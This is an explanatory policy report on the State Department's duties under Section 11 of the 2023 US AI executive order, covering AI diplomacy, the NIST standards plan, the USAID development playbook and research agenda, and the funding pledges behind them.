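# The State Department's tasks under Section 11 of the 2023 AI executive order, and what became of them

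## What Section 11 ordered in October 2023

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. It gave agencies across the federal government instructions on artificial intelligence (AI). Section 11, "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad", assigned the Department of State work on AI diplomacy, technical standards, global development and critical infrastructure. State was to lead some of this work and support other departments in the rest. President Donald Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025.

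Foreign policy accounted for a small share of the order's tasks. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024), from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, counts more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities. It lists six requirements under Section 11, compared with 27 under the section on safety and security and 29 under the section on the government's own use of AI. The order also gave State tasks outside Section 11, such as streamlining visas for foreigners coming to study or work on AI.

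The order defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. Section 11 does not narrow that definition to chatbots or to the most powerful models.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

Biden acted by executive order largely because Congress could not agree on an AI law, according to *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The administration left "understaffed U.S. agencies" to carry out the resulting plans.

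An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the agencies under him. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives a general power to issue them, but it is widely accepted that the president has that power, as *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains. An order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated to him. In foreign relations, presidents often rely on their constitutional powers. The opening line of Biden's order cites "the Constitution and the laws" without naming a statute. That was probably enough for most of Section 11, since presidents routinely tell their secretaries of state to talk to allies.

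Funding was a harder constraint. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) explains that an executive order cannot draw more from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated. Section 13 of Biden's order accordingly makes all the work "subject to the availability of appropriations". Section 11 provides no money, so each agency had to find the staff and funds within whatever budget Congress gave it.

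Outsiders such as aid groups and AI companies also could not sue under the order if State missed a deadline. Under Section 13, the order creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, its agencies or its officials. Pressure to deliver had to come from inside the executive branch, from the president and the White House AI Council, which Biden set up in Section 12 to coordinate timely implementation. The president's deputy chief of staff for policy chaired the council, and the Secretary of State had a seat.

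Executive orders remain in force after the president who signed them leaves office, Richards notes, but a successor can generally revoke them with a new order and need not consult Congress. For example, George H. W. Bush issued a rule about union notices in federal contractors' workplaces in 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush restored it in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in 2009. Congress can protect an order by writing it into statute.

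Even an order that stays in force may not achieve its aim. The Congressional Research Service cites Obama's 2009 order on the Guantánamo Bay detention facility. His administration presented the order as the first step toward closing the facility, which was still open in July 2024.

### The agencies

Biden assigned the State Department's tasks to the Secretary of State, not to a specific office within the department. Two offices could reasonably have taken them on. One was the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (the cyber bureau), which dates from April 2022 and handles diplomacy on cybersecurity, telecommunications and internet freedom under a Senate-confirmed ambassador-at-large. It had only 108 positions and about $24 million a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Cyber Diplomacy* (Love-Grayer, 2025), testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office, the federal audit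 agency.

The second was the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which State created in January 2023. It led the department's strategy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, and reported directly to the Secretary. The cyber bureau, which reported to the Deputy Secretary, was larger and was headed by an ambassador, but it had a smaller remit on AI when State received the order. Bureau officials told the auditors that the two offices' work overlapped in places, such as where AI policy involved broader questions of internet governance.

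Secretary of State Marco Rubio moved the cyber bureau under the department's economic growth office in April 2025, according to Nextgov's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025). Matishak (2026) reported in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate* that the reorganisation divided the bureau into three entities and cut its staff.

State shared the development tasks with the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the government's lead agency for humanitarian and development aid. In the 2024 fiscal year, USAID managed more than $35 billion and worked in about 130 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development* (2025). A playbook on AI in poor countries would need to draw on USAID's field missions and ongoing projects. Under a 1998 statute, the USAID administrator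 reports to the Secretary of State and is under the Secretary's direct authority.

The technical content came mostly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department that coordinates federal work on AI standards. In January 2023 NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI systems. The framework has four functions, which Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a consultancy's handbook for financial firms, describes in practical terms:

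- Govern: set policies, lines of accountability and a tolerance for risk across the organisation.
- Map: work out the context and possible impacts of a system before building or buying it.
- Measure: test the system, including for fairness and for drift in its performance over time.
- Manage: treat the risks, keep monitoring them and respond when something goes wrong.

These functions support the qualities that make an AI system trustworthy, including safety, security, privacy, transparency and the control of harmful bias. Three of Section 11's four subsections depend on the framework. Commerce had to follow its principles in the standards work, State and USAID had to adapt it for use abroad, and the infrastructure guidelines that Homeland Security was to promote overseas had to incorporate it.

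### Who had to do what, and by when

Section 11 has four subsections, (a) to (d). Biden set most of the deadlines as a number of days from the date of the order.

| Subsection | Lead | Partners | Product | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Diplomacy | State | White House advisers on national security, economic policy and science; other agencies | None | No date |
| (b) Standards | Commerce | State; other agencies | Plan for global engagement on AI standards | 26 July 2024 (270 days) |
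| (b) Standards | Commerce | State; other agencies | Report to the president on priority actions taken under the plan | 180 days after the plan |
| (c) Development | State and USAID | Commerce, through NIST | AI in Global Development Playbook | 29 October 2024 (365 days) |
| (c) Development | State and USAID | Energy Department; National Science Foundation | Global AI Research Agenda | 29 October 2024 (365 days) |
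| (d) Infrastructure | Homeland Security | State; other agencies for consultation | Plan for promoting AI safety guidelines for critical infrastructure abroad | 26 July 2024 (270 days) |
| (d) Infrastructure | Homeland Security | State; other agencies for consultation | Report to the president on cross-border risks to US infrastructure | 180 days after the plan |

The deadline for each of the two reports depended on when the plan before it was finished. If both plans were finished on the last permitted day, both reports were due on 22 January 2025, the date Harris and Jaikaran give, which was two days after Biden's term ended. If a plan had been finished three days early, its report would have been due before the term ended.

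Subsection (c) opens with "Within 365 days of the date of this order", which applies to both documents listed beneath it, including the research agenda. The text does not support the same analysts' claim that the order prescribes no date for the agenda.

### Subsection (a): diplomacy

State's broadest task had two parts. The Secretary of State was to expand one-to-one and multilateral contacts with "international allies and partners" so that they would better understand American AI policy and cooperate more closely. The Secretary was also to lead efforts toward "a strong international framework" for managing AI's risks and using its benefits. Those efforts were to include encouraging allies to support voluntary commitments like those US companies had already made to the White House, and developing common regulatory and accountability principles for foreign nations.

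The first part explicitly excludes military and intelligence matters. The second part, on the international framework, does not repeat this exclusion, though subsection (b) does. It is hard to tell from the wording alone whether Biden's lawyers meant the framework to cover military AI.

Subsection (a) has no deadline and no named product, so it is missing from Harris and Jaikaran's table of Section 11, which covers only tasks with explicit deliverables. State could report progress on (a) but could never show that it had finished, whereas anyone can check whether a playbook exists and what date is on it. The order sets no baseline for the instruction to "expand engagements". Its 33 definitions do not include "international framework", so a treaty, a joint declaration or a series of summits might each have counted.

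The second part also made State the coordinator of the rest of the section, including the work that Commerce and Homeland Security led. The Secretary of State was therefore supposed to coordinate the standards effort while the Secretary of Commerce led it "in coordination with" State. Biden did not specify who would prevail if they disagreed. The same clause directs State to coordinate the activities under "subsections (b), (c), (d), and (e)", but Section 11 as published ends at (d), with no explanation of the extra letter.

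### Subsection (b): technical standards

A consensus standard is a technical document agreed on by the members of a recognised standards body, and companies usually adopt it by choice. Such standards can define what a term like "AI risk" means in a contract or specify how a laboratory tests a system, and they spread between countries more easily than laws do. Biden wanted the United States to work with allies and standards bodies to help advance their development, again outside military and intelligence areas.

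The order put the Secretary of Commerce in charge, with State in a coordinating role. Commerce had to establish a plan for global engagement. The order said the plan "may include" terminology, good practice in handling data, the trustworthiness and verification of AI systems, and risk management, so Commerce could omit any of these. The work had to follow the principles in the AI Risk Management Framework and in an existing government strategy on standards for critical and emerging technology.

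### Subsection (c): global development

State shared the lead on the playbook with USAID, and the instructions for it were the most detailed in the section. The playbook had to adapt the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST had written for American organisations, to the social, technical, economic, governance, human rights and security conditions of other countries. State and USAID also had to draw on lessons from existing AI projects in global development.

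The research agenda was to guide AI research outside the United States. It had to include principles, priorities and good practices for the safe and sustainable adoption of AI around the world. It also had to address AI's effects on labour markets in different countries and recommend ways to reduce the harm.

Of the six products in Section 11, the playbook was the only one that the order required anyone to make public. State and USAID had to "publish" the playbook but only "develop" the research agenda. Commerce had to "establish" its standards plan, Homeland Security had to "develop" its infrastructure plan, and the two follow-up reports were for the president. An agency could have met every other deadline without publishing anything, which limits what outsiders could later verify.

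### Subsection (d): critical infrastructure

The last subsection concerns two dangers to systems such as power grids and water supplies. Operators may cause a failure by building AI into these systems, or an attacker may use AI against them. The Secretary of Homeland Security, in coordination with the Secretary of State, was to lead work with allies to prevent, respond to and recover from such disruptions.

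Section 4.3(a) of the order required Homeland Security to write AI safety and security guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure by 27 April 2024. The department's plan under (d), due three months later, was to promote those guidelines through talks with groups of other countries. Harris and Jaikaran note that officials had to take steps toward making the guidelines mandatory inside the United States. Overseas, Homeland Security and State could only "encourage" their adoption.

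Commerce's report under (b) was to cover actions taken under its plan. Homeland Security's follow-up report was instead to set out priority actions against cross-border risks to US infrastructure, so the department could have met the requirement without telling the president whether any foreign operator had adopted the guidelines.

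## Diplomacy, standards and infrastructure, October 2023 to January 2025

Subsection (a) set no deadline and named no product, so the best evidence of State's diplomatic work is the series of international agreements that the United States sponsored, signed or helped to launch. On 30 October 2024, a year after Biden signed the order, the White House listed most of them as achievements in "Advancing U.S. Leadership Abroad". It credited them to "the Administration", usually without naming the department that had done the work.

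### Diplomacy

The White House's list includes the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023, where Vice President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

In March 2024 the United Nations General Assembly unanimously adopted a US-sponsored resolution on AI. More than 100 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The White House described it as a common vision for promoting the safe use of AI to address global challenges. The resolution was a recommendation and not legally binding, which probably made it easier for the United States and China to support the same text. The State Department runs the US mission to the United Nations, and its diplomats presumably did much of the negotiating.

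In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, a treaty open to countries outside Europe. The Council is a European human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Countries that ratify the convention must keep their public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, but they have more latitude over private companies. The United States had not ratified the convention when Biden left office, so it was not a party to it. Ratifying a treaty normally requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

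By October 2024 the United States had also led the drafting of a joint statement by the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that work together on human rights online. The coalition's 41 countries committed to responsible practices when their own agencies develop, use or buy AI. They promised to assess the effects of AI systems, keep monitoring the systems, train the people who work with them and give the public access to a remedy when something goes wrong. The statement is more specific than a general vision for AI, but its commitments are political, and no court or inspector enforces them.

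State's role is clearest in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. State and Commerce hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, according to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024). The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Commerce's AI Safety Institute chaired the network, so State did not lead the technical work.

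The members describe the network in their joint mission statement as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". The statement does not commit them to any particular test or rule, but they agreed on four areas of work: research, good practice in testing, common approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. They also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility.

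Before the launch, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model, covering its general academic knowledge, its ability in several languages and its tendency to make things up when answering from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which is a problem for governments that want to rely on each other's tests. At the launch, governments and foundations committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content. That total includes $3.8 million from USAID for a broader programme on safe AI in its partner countries.

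Subsection (a) asked State to help develop common regulatory and accountability principles for foreign nations, and these agreements did more for accountability than for regulation. The Freedom Online Coalition's statement lists accountability principles, and the convention puts similar ideas into treaty law. But both deal mainly with governments' own use of AI and leave open what foreign regulators should require of AI companies.

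The order also asked State to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments like those that US companies had made to the White House. In July 2024, the White House announced that Apple had joined the 15 companies already taking part. None of the agreements above is a set of company commitments. The closest foreign equivalent was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies from several countries made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, but the British and South Korean governments announced those. The G7 countries released a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers through their Hiroshima Process on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed the order, so the order cannot have produced it. NIST cited the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima Process as groundwork for the network's approach to risk assessment. State may have pressed allies to support them, but the White House's October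 2024 list of achievements abroad includes neither.

That list does include the Political Declaration on the Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US-led set of norms for military AI that creates no legal obligations. The number of countries endorsing it rose from 55 in July 2024 to 56 in October. Section 11 excluded military matters from its instruction that State expand its engagements, so it is odd to count the declaration there unless the White House regarded it as part of the "international framework".

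### The standards plan

Commerce finished the standards plan a day before the deadline. NIST's editorial board approved *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) on 25 July 2024. NIST had asked for public input in December 2023, received more than 65 comments on AI standards, and held listening sessions with governments, companies, academics and civil society. It published a draft in April 2024 and revised it after 57 further comments. NIST's list of commenters on the draft includes OpenAI, Microsoft, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and the attorney general of Tennessee together with 13 states.

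NIST addressed the plan's recommendations to companies, universities and civil society as well as federal agencies, because private organisations lead the development of most American technical standards and the government takes part as one member among many. The plan also covers the research that has to come before a standard and the tools, such as test datasets, that help people apply it.

NIST wanted this work to achieve four outcomes:

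- Standards that are scientifically sound and that people will adopt. Most AI standards are voluntary, so organisations have to find them useful. NIST warned that a standard written ahead of the science could turn out unhelpful or "even technically incoherent".
- Standards that reflect the needs of people around the world. Poorer countries may gain a great deal from AI in farming or health care, but they are also more exposed to some risks, such as disruption of their labour markets. Standards may miss these concerns if those countries have no real part in writing them.
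- An open and transparent process in which participants reach consensus. NIST wanted to keep the private sector in the lead.
- Stronger international relationships. Experts who meet in standards bodies may go on exchanging information outside them, and companies and diplomats can build on those contacts.

NIST then sorted possible topics into three tiers based on how widely people recognised the need for a standard, how much international involvement would improve it, how much an early standard would help, and whether the science was good enough. It judged these qualitatively, without a scoring system, and said that the field needed a more rigorous way to decide when a topic is ready.

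| Tier | Example | What already existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Showing where digital content came from | Work on recording a file's origin in its metadata | Better evidence on watermarks and on tools that detect AI-generated content |
| Needed, but the science is less mature | Measuring the energy use of AI models | Research on methods and metrics | A standardised approach |
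| Needed, but requires foundational work | Explaining how an AI system reached a decision | Many proposed techniques | Evidence of which techniques are useful, and for what |

The top tier has eight topics, including all four that the order had suggested.

Even some top-tier topics were only partly ready. NIST preferred standards that specify a result and let organisations choose how to reach it. Such standards need agreed measurements, and some important methods were still unsettled, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A requirement that a system be "robust", for example, is of little use until people agree on how to measure robustness. NIST thought frameworks for managing risk, such as its own, were especially important in the meantime, because an organisation can follow a sound process before those measurements exist.

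The recommended activities fall into three groups. The first is direct work on standards, through more research on the priority topics, more participation in standards bodies and more tools to help people apply the results. The second is bringing in people who rarely take part. For this, NIST suggested translating documents, paying for training in low- and middle-income countries, and sending a standards "roadshow" to AI conferences, where many researchers know little about how standards work.

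The third group is about persuading other governments to rely on international standards instead of competing national ones. Countries had already begun to write their own AI frameworks. Officials can compare two frameworks with a "crosswalk", a document that matches their corresponding parts. NIST considered crosswalks a useful stopgap but preferred a single international standard, which tends to last longer and win wider acceptance.

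### State's share of the standards work

After its general recommendations, NIST listed 21 high-priority actions for the US government and suggested lead agencies for each. State is named in 11 of them, including all five on aligning countries' approaches, but in none of the four on building capacity at home.

Much of State's work was ordinary diplomacy. State and Commerce were to work with allies to put shared principles for AI standards into multilateral statements. State was also to discuss AI standards in bilateral talks on AI policy, working with the National Science Foundation and Commerce's trade office, and to use existing diplomatic contacts to bring technical experts together. The only action that named State alone was to tell other countries, through diplomatic channels, about American progress on the technical work behind AI standards.

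NIST also proposed that State, USAID and two trade agencies use foreign assistance funds to train people in partner countries and support their participation in standards bodies. Under the plan, State would help translate American documents. NIST presented all 21 actions as suggestions, with no budgets or completion dates, so State could have done very little without clearly breaking the plan.

### The response from industry

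The industry comments most relevant to State's diplomacy concerned speed and the role of governments. The Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives of large US companies, supported the draft overall. It pointed out that NIST itself had described some other countries' "top-down" approaches as slow and their standards as less useful. It wanted NIST to put more emphasis on the American model and on working with industry fast enough to keep up with AI.

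NIST published no point-by-point reply showing how it treated this request. It did address the substance in the final plan, where it called for keeping the private sector in the lead and advised participants to consider "existing mechanisms for shortening development processes". NIST also conceded that international consensus standards "are typically much slower-moving" than national frameworks. I think the Roundtable's two wishes partly conflict, since an open process with participants from many countries will usually take longer than one run by a few companies or a single government.

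The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates the country's private standards system, compiled a response from its members' submissions (ANSI, 2024). It urged the government to keep giving priority to standards that apply across many industries. The final plan recommends developing such standards so that individual industries have to adapt them as little as possible, while leaving room for specialised ones.

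### The infrastructure guidelines and the plan to promote them

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) needed guidelines before it could promote them under subsection (d), and it released them on 29 April 2024 (DHS 2024). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the release met the order's 180-day deadline. The deadline fell two days earlier, on Saturday 27 April, although officials may have finished the guidelines by then.

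The guidelines apply to owners and operators in all 16 sectors the government classes as critical infrastructure. They divide the risks into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in how people design or install AI. They advise operators to build a culture of risk management, understand how they use AI and what could go wrong, set up ways to track the risks, and act on them. These steps closely follow the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

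The plan to promote the guidelines abroad is much less well documented, and DHS does not appear to have published it. In October 2024 the White House said that NIST and DHS had developed "comprehensive plans", NIST's on standards and DHS's on "AI-related critical infrastructure topics", but it gave no details of the DHS plan. In July, when the plan was due, the White House had listed five achievements under American leadership abroad, without mentioning the plan.

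One other account probably describes the same document. Werner (2024), in *DHS Marks 270 Days Since President Biden's AI Executive Order*, wrote on an AI auditing company's website that DHS had developed an "AI International Engagement Plan". It covered work with Canada, Mexico, the European Union and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries. The plan focused on cybersecurity and cross-border infrastructure, and emphasised sharing lessons and information about threats. If this is the plan that subsection (d) required, the White House was not the only source to report its existence. But Werner does not mention encouraging foreign operators to adopt the April guidelines, which was the plan's purpose under the order, or describe State's role.

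Two later statements from DHS are not evidence about this plan. In October 2024 CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS that led the writing of the guidelines, published an international strategy to be carried out in coordination with State (CISA, 2024). Its three goals, stated with no mention of AI, are to strengthen foreign infrastructure on which the United States depends, improve cyber defence and coordinate the agency's own work abroad. Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas said that he wanted the department's separate, voluntary AI framework of November 2024 adopted "across the Atlantic, internationally", as Government Technology reported. His remark suggests that promoting American guidance abroad was still an aim late in Biden's term, although adoption at home came first.

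### Did the agencies finish on schedule?

The White House announced in July 2024 that agencies had completed all of the order's 270-day actions on schedule. In October it said they had met the deadline for every action due in the order's first year, "more than one hundred in all". Both statements are the administration's own account of its performance.

Within Section 11, the claim is easy to confirm for the standards plan, which is public and dated, but it means little for subsection (a), which had no deadline. The White House was also inconsistent about at least one date. In July it said agencies had "launched" the network of AI safety institutes, but in October it said the network would "formally launch in November".

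Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and its partners carried out the most thorough outside check, dividing the order into 150 requirements and tracking them in a public spreadsheet. Stanford HAI marked a requirement as implemented only if there was enough public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheet. For example, the White House said the government's personnel office had shared advice on hiring technical experts for law enforcement. The researchers found no other evidence and marked the requirement "not verifiably implemented".

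Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* verified 11 of the 21 requirements due within 90 days that the White House had declared complete, and 49 of 69 at 180 days. This does not mean that agencies had failed to do the rest. At the 90-day point, Stanford HAI found eight more requirements in progress, and some work may have been complete but unpublished. That could easily be true of the infrastructure plan.

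The researchers last updated the spreadsheet's assessments on 18 June 2024, more than a month before the standards and infrastructure plans were due, so they never assessed whether agencies had completed either plan. A later Government Accountability Office report describes the government's AI requirements and the bodies that oversee them, but its stated objectives did not include checking whether agencies had carried out Biden's order.

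## The development playbook, the research agenda and their funding, 2024

On 23 September 2024, before the 29 October deadline, State and USAID released the two documents that subsection (c) required, the AI in Global Development Playbook and the Global AI Research Agenda. Secretary of State Antony Blinken presented them in New York during the annual meeting of the United Nations General Assembly. At the same event he launched a partnership between State and eight AI companies and announced money for AI work in developing countries.

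### How the agencies gathered views

USAID asked the public for help with the Playbook on 26 January 2024. Its request for information, *AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024), contained 18 questions and gave people five weeks to reply in no more than ten pages. Some questions were about which uses of AI would most help or harm poorer countries. Others were about what those countries lacked, such as data, computing power and trained staff. The last group was about policy, including AI's effects on local labour markets and how to hold someone accountable when an AI system causes harm.

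Officials especially wanted to hear from people living or working in low- and middle-income countries, but they published the request in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, which few of them were likely to read. The two agencies also collected views at *AI in global development* (2024), a workshop organised by AI for Good, a United Nations programme on AI.

One detailed reply came from Stanford HAI and The Asia Foundation, a development nonprofit. *Response to USAID's Request for Information on AI in Global Development Playbook* (Meinhardt, Friedman, Badi Uz Zaman et al., 2024) urged USAID to start from local conditions, which differ greatly among developing countries. Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Vietnam have laws that keep citizens' data inside the country. A developer there who wants to train a model on local data may need computing power at home, which free credit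 for a cloud service hosted abroad would not provide. In 2023 Vietnam had 32 data centres, but Bangladesh had only seven and Sri Lanka three.

Stanford HAI and The Asia Foundation were also worried about jobs. Call centres and other outsourced services have helped several Asian economies grow, and the Philippines alone had 717 call centres. Some online retailers had already replaced their entire customer service teams with systems based on ChatGPT. AI also creates work labelling data and moderating content, but much of it is badly paid, and moderators in Kenya had petitioned parliament to investigate the companies involved. The respondents wanted USAID to promote fair wages and benefits for these workers and to fund local groups trying other ways of developing AI.

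The respondents also saw large benefits. Household surveys are slow and expensive, so governments often cannot tell whether a policy has reduced poverty. Stanford researchers had used machine learning to estimate household wealth in Uganda from cheap existing data, and found that extending the electricity grid had increased that wealth. The respondents proposed a shared international research institute or platform to help developing countries do more of this work together.

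The request about the research agenda followed on 14 March, with less than four weeks for replies. In USAID's *Global AI Research Agenda* (2024), officials wrote that the order directed them to "publish" the agenda, although the order only required them to "develop" it.

### What the Playbook recommends

The finished *AI in Global Development Playbook* (USAID, 2024) is 46 pages long. It is for governments, companies, philanthropies and aid workers, and its recommendations draw on consultation with hundreds of people. Its executive summary, republished in ICTworks' *Introducing the United States AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024), groups the recommendations into eight areas:

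- Skills and work: train more people to use and build AI, and protect workers with social safety nets and negotiations that include unions.
- Infrastructure: extend internet access and reliable energy, giving priority to energy-efficient AI systems.
- Computing power: make cloud services and data storage cheaper. One way is to widen access to application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a developer use a model running on another company's computers.
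- Data: build datasets that reflect local languages, cultures and populations.
- Evidence: test AI in development projects and publish the results, so that funders know what is worth expanding.
- Governance: protect people against abuses such as unlawful surveillance, disinformation and sexual deepfakes.
- Openness: make AI models, and the way governments set AI policy, easier for outsiders to understand.
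- Climate: use AI to save energy in other industries while reducing the energy that AI itself consumes.

Several of these recommendations match what Stanford HAI and The Asia Foundation had urged, particularly on connectivity, computing power and local data. The summary does not mention their proposed research institute or pay for data labellers, although it calls for action on new risks to workers' rights. Hundreds of people were consulted, so it is hard to credit any recommendation to one reply.

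The order required State and USAID to adapt NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to other countries. The framework is mainly for organisations that build or use AI and can manage their own risks. Some of what these organisations need may not exist in poorer countries. For instance, a hospital cannot properly test a diagnostic chatbot in a local language if nobody has collected enough medical text in that language. The Playbook therefore combines advice on reducing the risks of AI systems with advice on developing resources such as datasets, skills and regulation.

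The Playbook is broader than the framework but less precise. The framework takes an organisation through a process, whereas many of the Playbook's recommendations need several governments and companies to act together. The executive summary sets no targets or dates for them. It also leaves some hard choices open. For example, more computing power usually means more energy use, and "careful consideration" of the environment does not specify how much extra energy use a government should accept.

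### An example from Mexico

State and USAID also had to draw on lessons from existing AI projects, and the Playbook includes case studies. In a separate online showcase of its AI work, USAID described a project in Guanajuato, Mexico, that illustrates the kind of lessons available.

Guanajuato's education ministry had an AI system that identified students at risk of dropping out so that schools could step in early. The consultancy Itad and three partner organisations examined the system with funding from a USAID competition on gender bias in AI. They found that it could miss up to 4% of at-risk girls. Those girls might get no extra help, and their teachers would have no obvious sign of the error.

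The team analysed anonymised student data with AI Fairness 360, IBM software for finding and reducing bias, and adjusted the system. They also ran workshops for teachers and local officials, who needed to understand how gender could affect the predictions they used. Finally, they wrote an ethics guide and checklist for policymakers, which civil servants anywhere can use for free, and presented their lessons to education officials from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu.

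These steps fit the framework's four functions quite well. The team worked out whom the system could harm (map), tested for that harm (measure), corrected it (manage) and left officials with a procedure for future systems (govern). But USAID was describing its own success, and it gave no figures on how many more girls the corrected system identified or how many of them stayed in school.

### The research agenda

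The Research Agenda was for universities, funders and other research organisations. In March 2024, USAID and State set three goals for it: to promote responsible AI research through international partnerships, to identify important questions about how AI affects people in different parts of the world, and to address AI's effects on labour markets.

Their draft outline began with principles for international research and good research practice. It then listed five priorities:

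- how people interact with AI in different social and economic settings
- basic AI research through international collaboration and shared infrastructure
- uses of AI against global problems such as climate change, hunger and disease
- misuse of AI, including surveillance and gender-based violence
- safe, secure, inclusive and trustworthy AI

The last part of the outline covered labour markets. Blinken described the finished agenda in similar terms, saying it set out principles, priorities and practices for AI research with international partners.

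This structure nominally covers both of the order's requirements for the agenda. The principles, practices and priorities address the guidance on safe and beneficial adoption, and the final part addresses the requirement on labour markets. The outline is most specific where it names a problem that researchers could study, such as the use of AI in gender-based violence. The last priority is the vaguest, since it largely repeats the order's language and could cover most AI safety research.

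USAID explained that companies in rich countries rely on workers elsewhere to label data and give feedback on a model's answers. People around the world can then use the finished model, which may change how much work there is, what it pays and what it involves. Workers could therefore help train a system that later reduces demand for work in their own country.

The consultation was weaker on what to do about this. None of USAID's six topics for comment was specifically about labour markets, and job losses appeared only as an example in a question about how to study AI's effects on people safely and ethically. The Playbook request had included a direct question on labour markets, and the same agencies could have used those answers for both documents. The measures in the Playbook's executive summary, such as safety nets and negotiations with unions, are sensible but general. They do not settle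 who would pay for a safety net in a country that loses much of its outsourcing industry and the taxes it provides.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, also wrote about workers in its commentary *Prioritizing Workers in the US Global AI Research Agenda*. It called the Playbook "a step forward" for American leadership on global AI policy but warned that AI could harm vulnerable populations.

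### The human rights profile

State had released a related document in July 2024, the Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, which Section 11 did not name or require. NIST uses "profile" to mean a version of its AI Risk Management Framework adapted to a particular setting or concern, in this case human rights.

State said that the profile gave concrete recommendations for assessing and managing AI's effects on human rights. This broadens the idea of risk beyond what an organisation might consider first, such as its own losses or a system's average accuracy. A system can be accurate on average and still violate someone's rights. In Guanajuato, for example, a human rights assessment would consider girls' equal access to education as well as the overall error rate. Like NIST's framework, the profile was voluntary.

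### The money

Neither document came with its own funding. The Playbook ends with a general promise, quoted by The Living Library, that the United States "will continue to support" poorer countries through funding, advocacy and convening. The Playbook's recommendations were voluntary, and the research agenda could influence research only if funders chose to use it.

Blinken announced specific sums in September 2024, but these were for the new partnership and a range of other programmes. According to the State Department's fact sheet, *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024), the department intended to spend $10 million of foreign aid on widening access to AI and supporting the partnership's aims, "subject to the availability of funds". It also planned to work with Congress to provide another $23 million.

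More than half of the $23 million was for using AI to advance democracy, human and labour rights, and justice. About $5 million was for educational and cultural exchanges, and more than $3 million for programmes that use AI to detect disinformation and prevent online hate from leading to violence against religious minorities. Smaller amounts would go to an AI policy framework for the Organization of American States and to a USAID programme on responsible AI.

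Blinken (2024), in *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Advancing Sustainable Development*, said more firmly that State and USAID "will spend $33 million". The fact sheet is the better guide to what the government had committed to, because it describes plans that still depended on available funds and on Congress. Neither the fact sheet nor the speech reports that any of the money had been spent.

State and the eight companies jointly committed "more than $100 million", by State's count, to the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. The partnership aimed to give developing countries more access to AI models and computing power, to train people, and to expand local datasets. State did not explain how it calculated the total, and the companies' individual announcements mixed new pledges with wider programmes.

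| Company | Linked to the partnership or launched with it | Wider or continuing programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $10 million in cloud credits | Free AI training for two million more people by 2025 |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million in access to its Claude models for government projects | None listed |
| Google | $10 million for the aims of its memorandum with State | $120 million for AI education; $275 million for AI projects and research |
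| IBM | No separate sum | Up to $45 million in expertise and technology by the end of 2028 |
| Meta | No separate sum | More than $10 million for open-source AI in 2024 and 2025 |
| Microsoft | More than $12 billion for data centres, connectivity and training in 2024 and 2025 | Broadband plans for 250 million people |
| Nvidia | $10 million a year in training | Support for nearly 5,000 start-ups in emerging economies |
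| OpenAI | An initial $1 million in API credits through its new OpenAI Academy | None listed |

Microsoft's figure is about 120 times the partnership's stated total, so State cannot have counted all of it. The period it covers also began almost nine months before the launch, and a company building data centres in growing markets would probably have made much of this investment anyway. IBM's $45 million came from extending an existing pledge on environmental projects.

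Excluding Microsoft, the sums in the middle column add up to about $32 million, counting one year of Nvidia's training. Adding IBM's and Meta's wider programmes brings the companies' total to about $87 million, and State's planned $33 million would raise it to $120 million. State may have reached "more than $100 million" in a similar way. If so, the total depended heavily on programmes not specific to the partnership.

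Much of the corporate support also came as credits or access to the companies' own products. This can be very useful to a small developer who could not otherwise afford them, but it may cost the company less than its stated value. A recipient who builds a service on these products may have to start paying when the support runs out.

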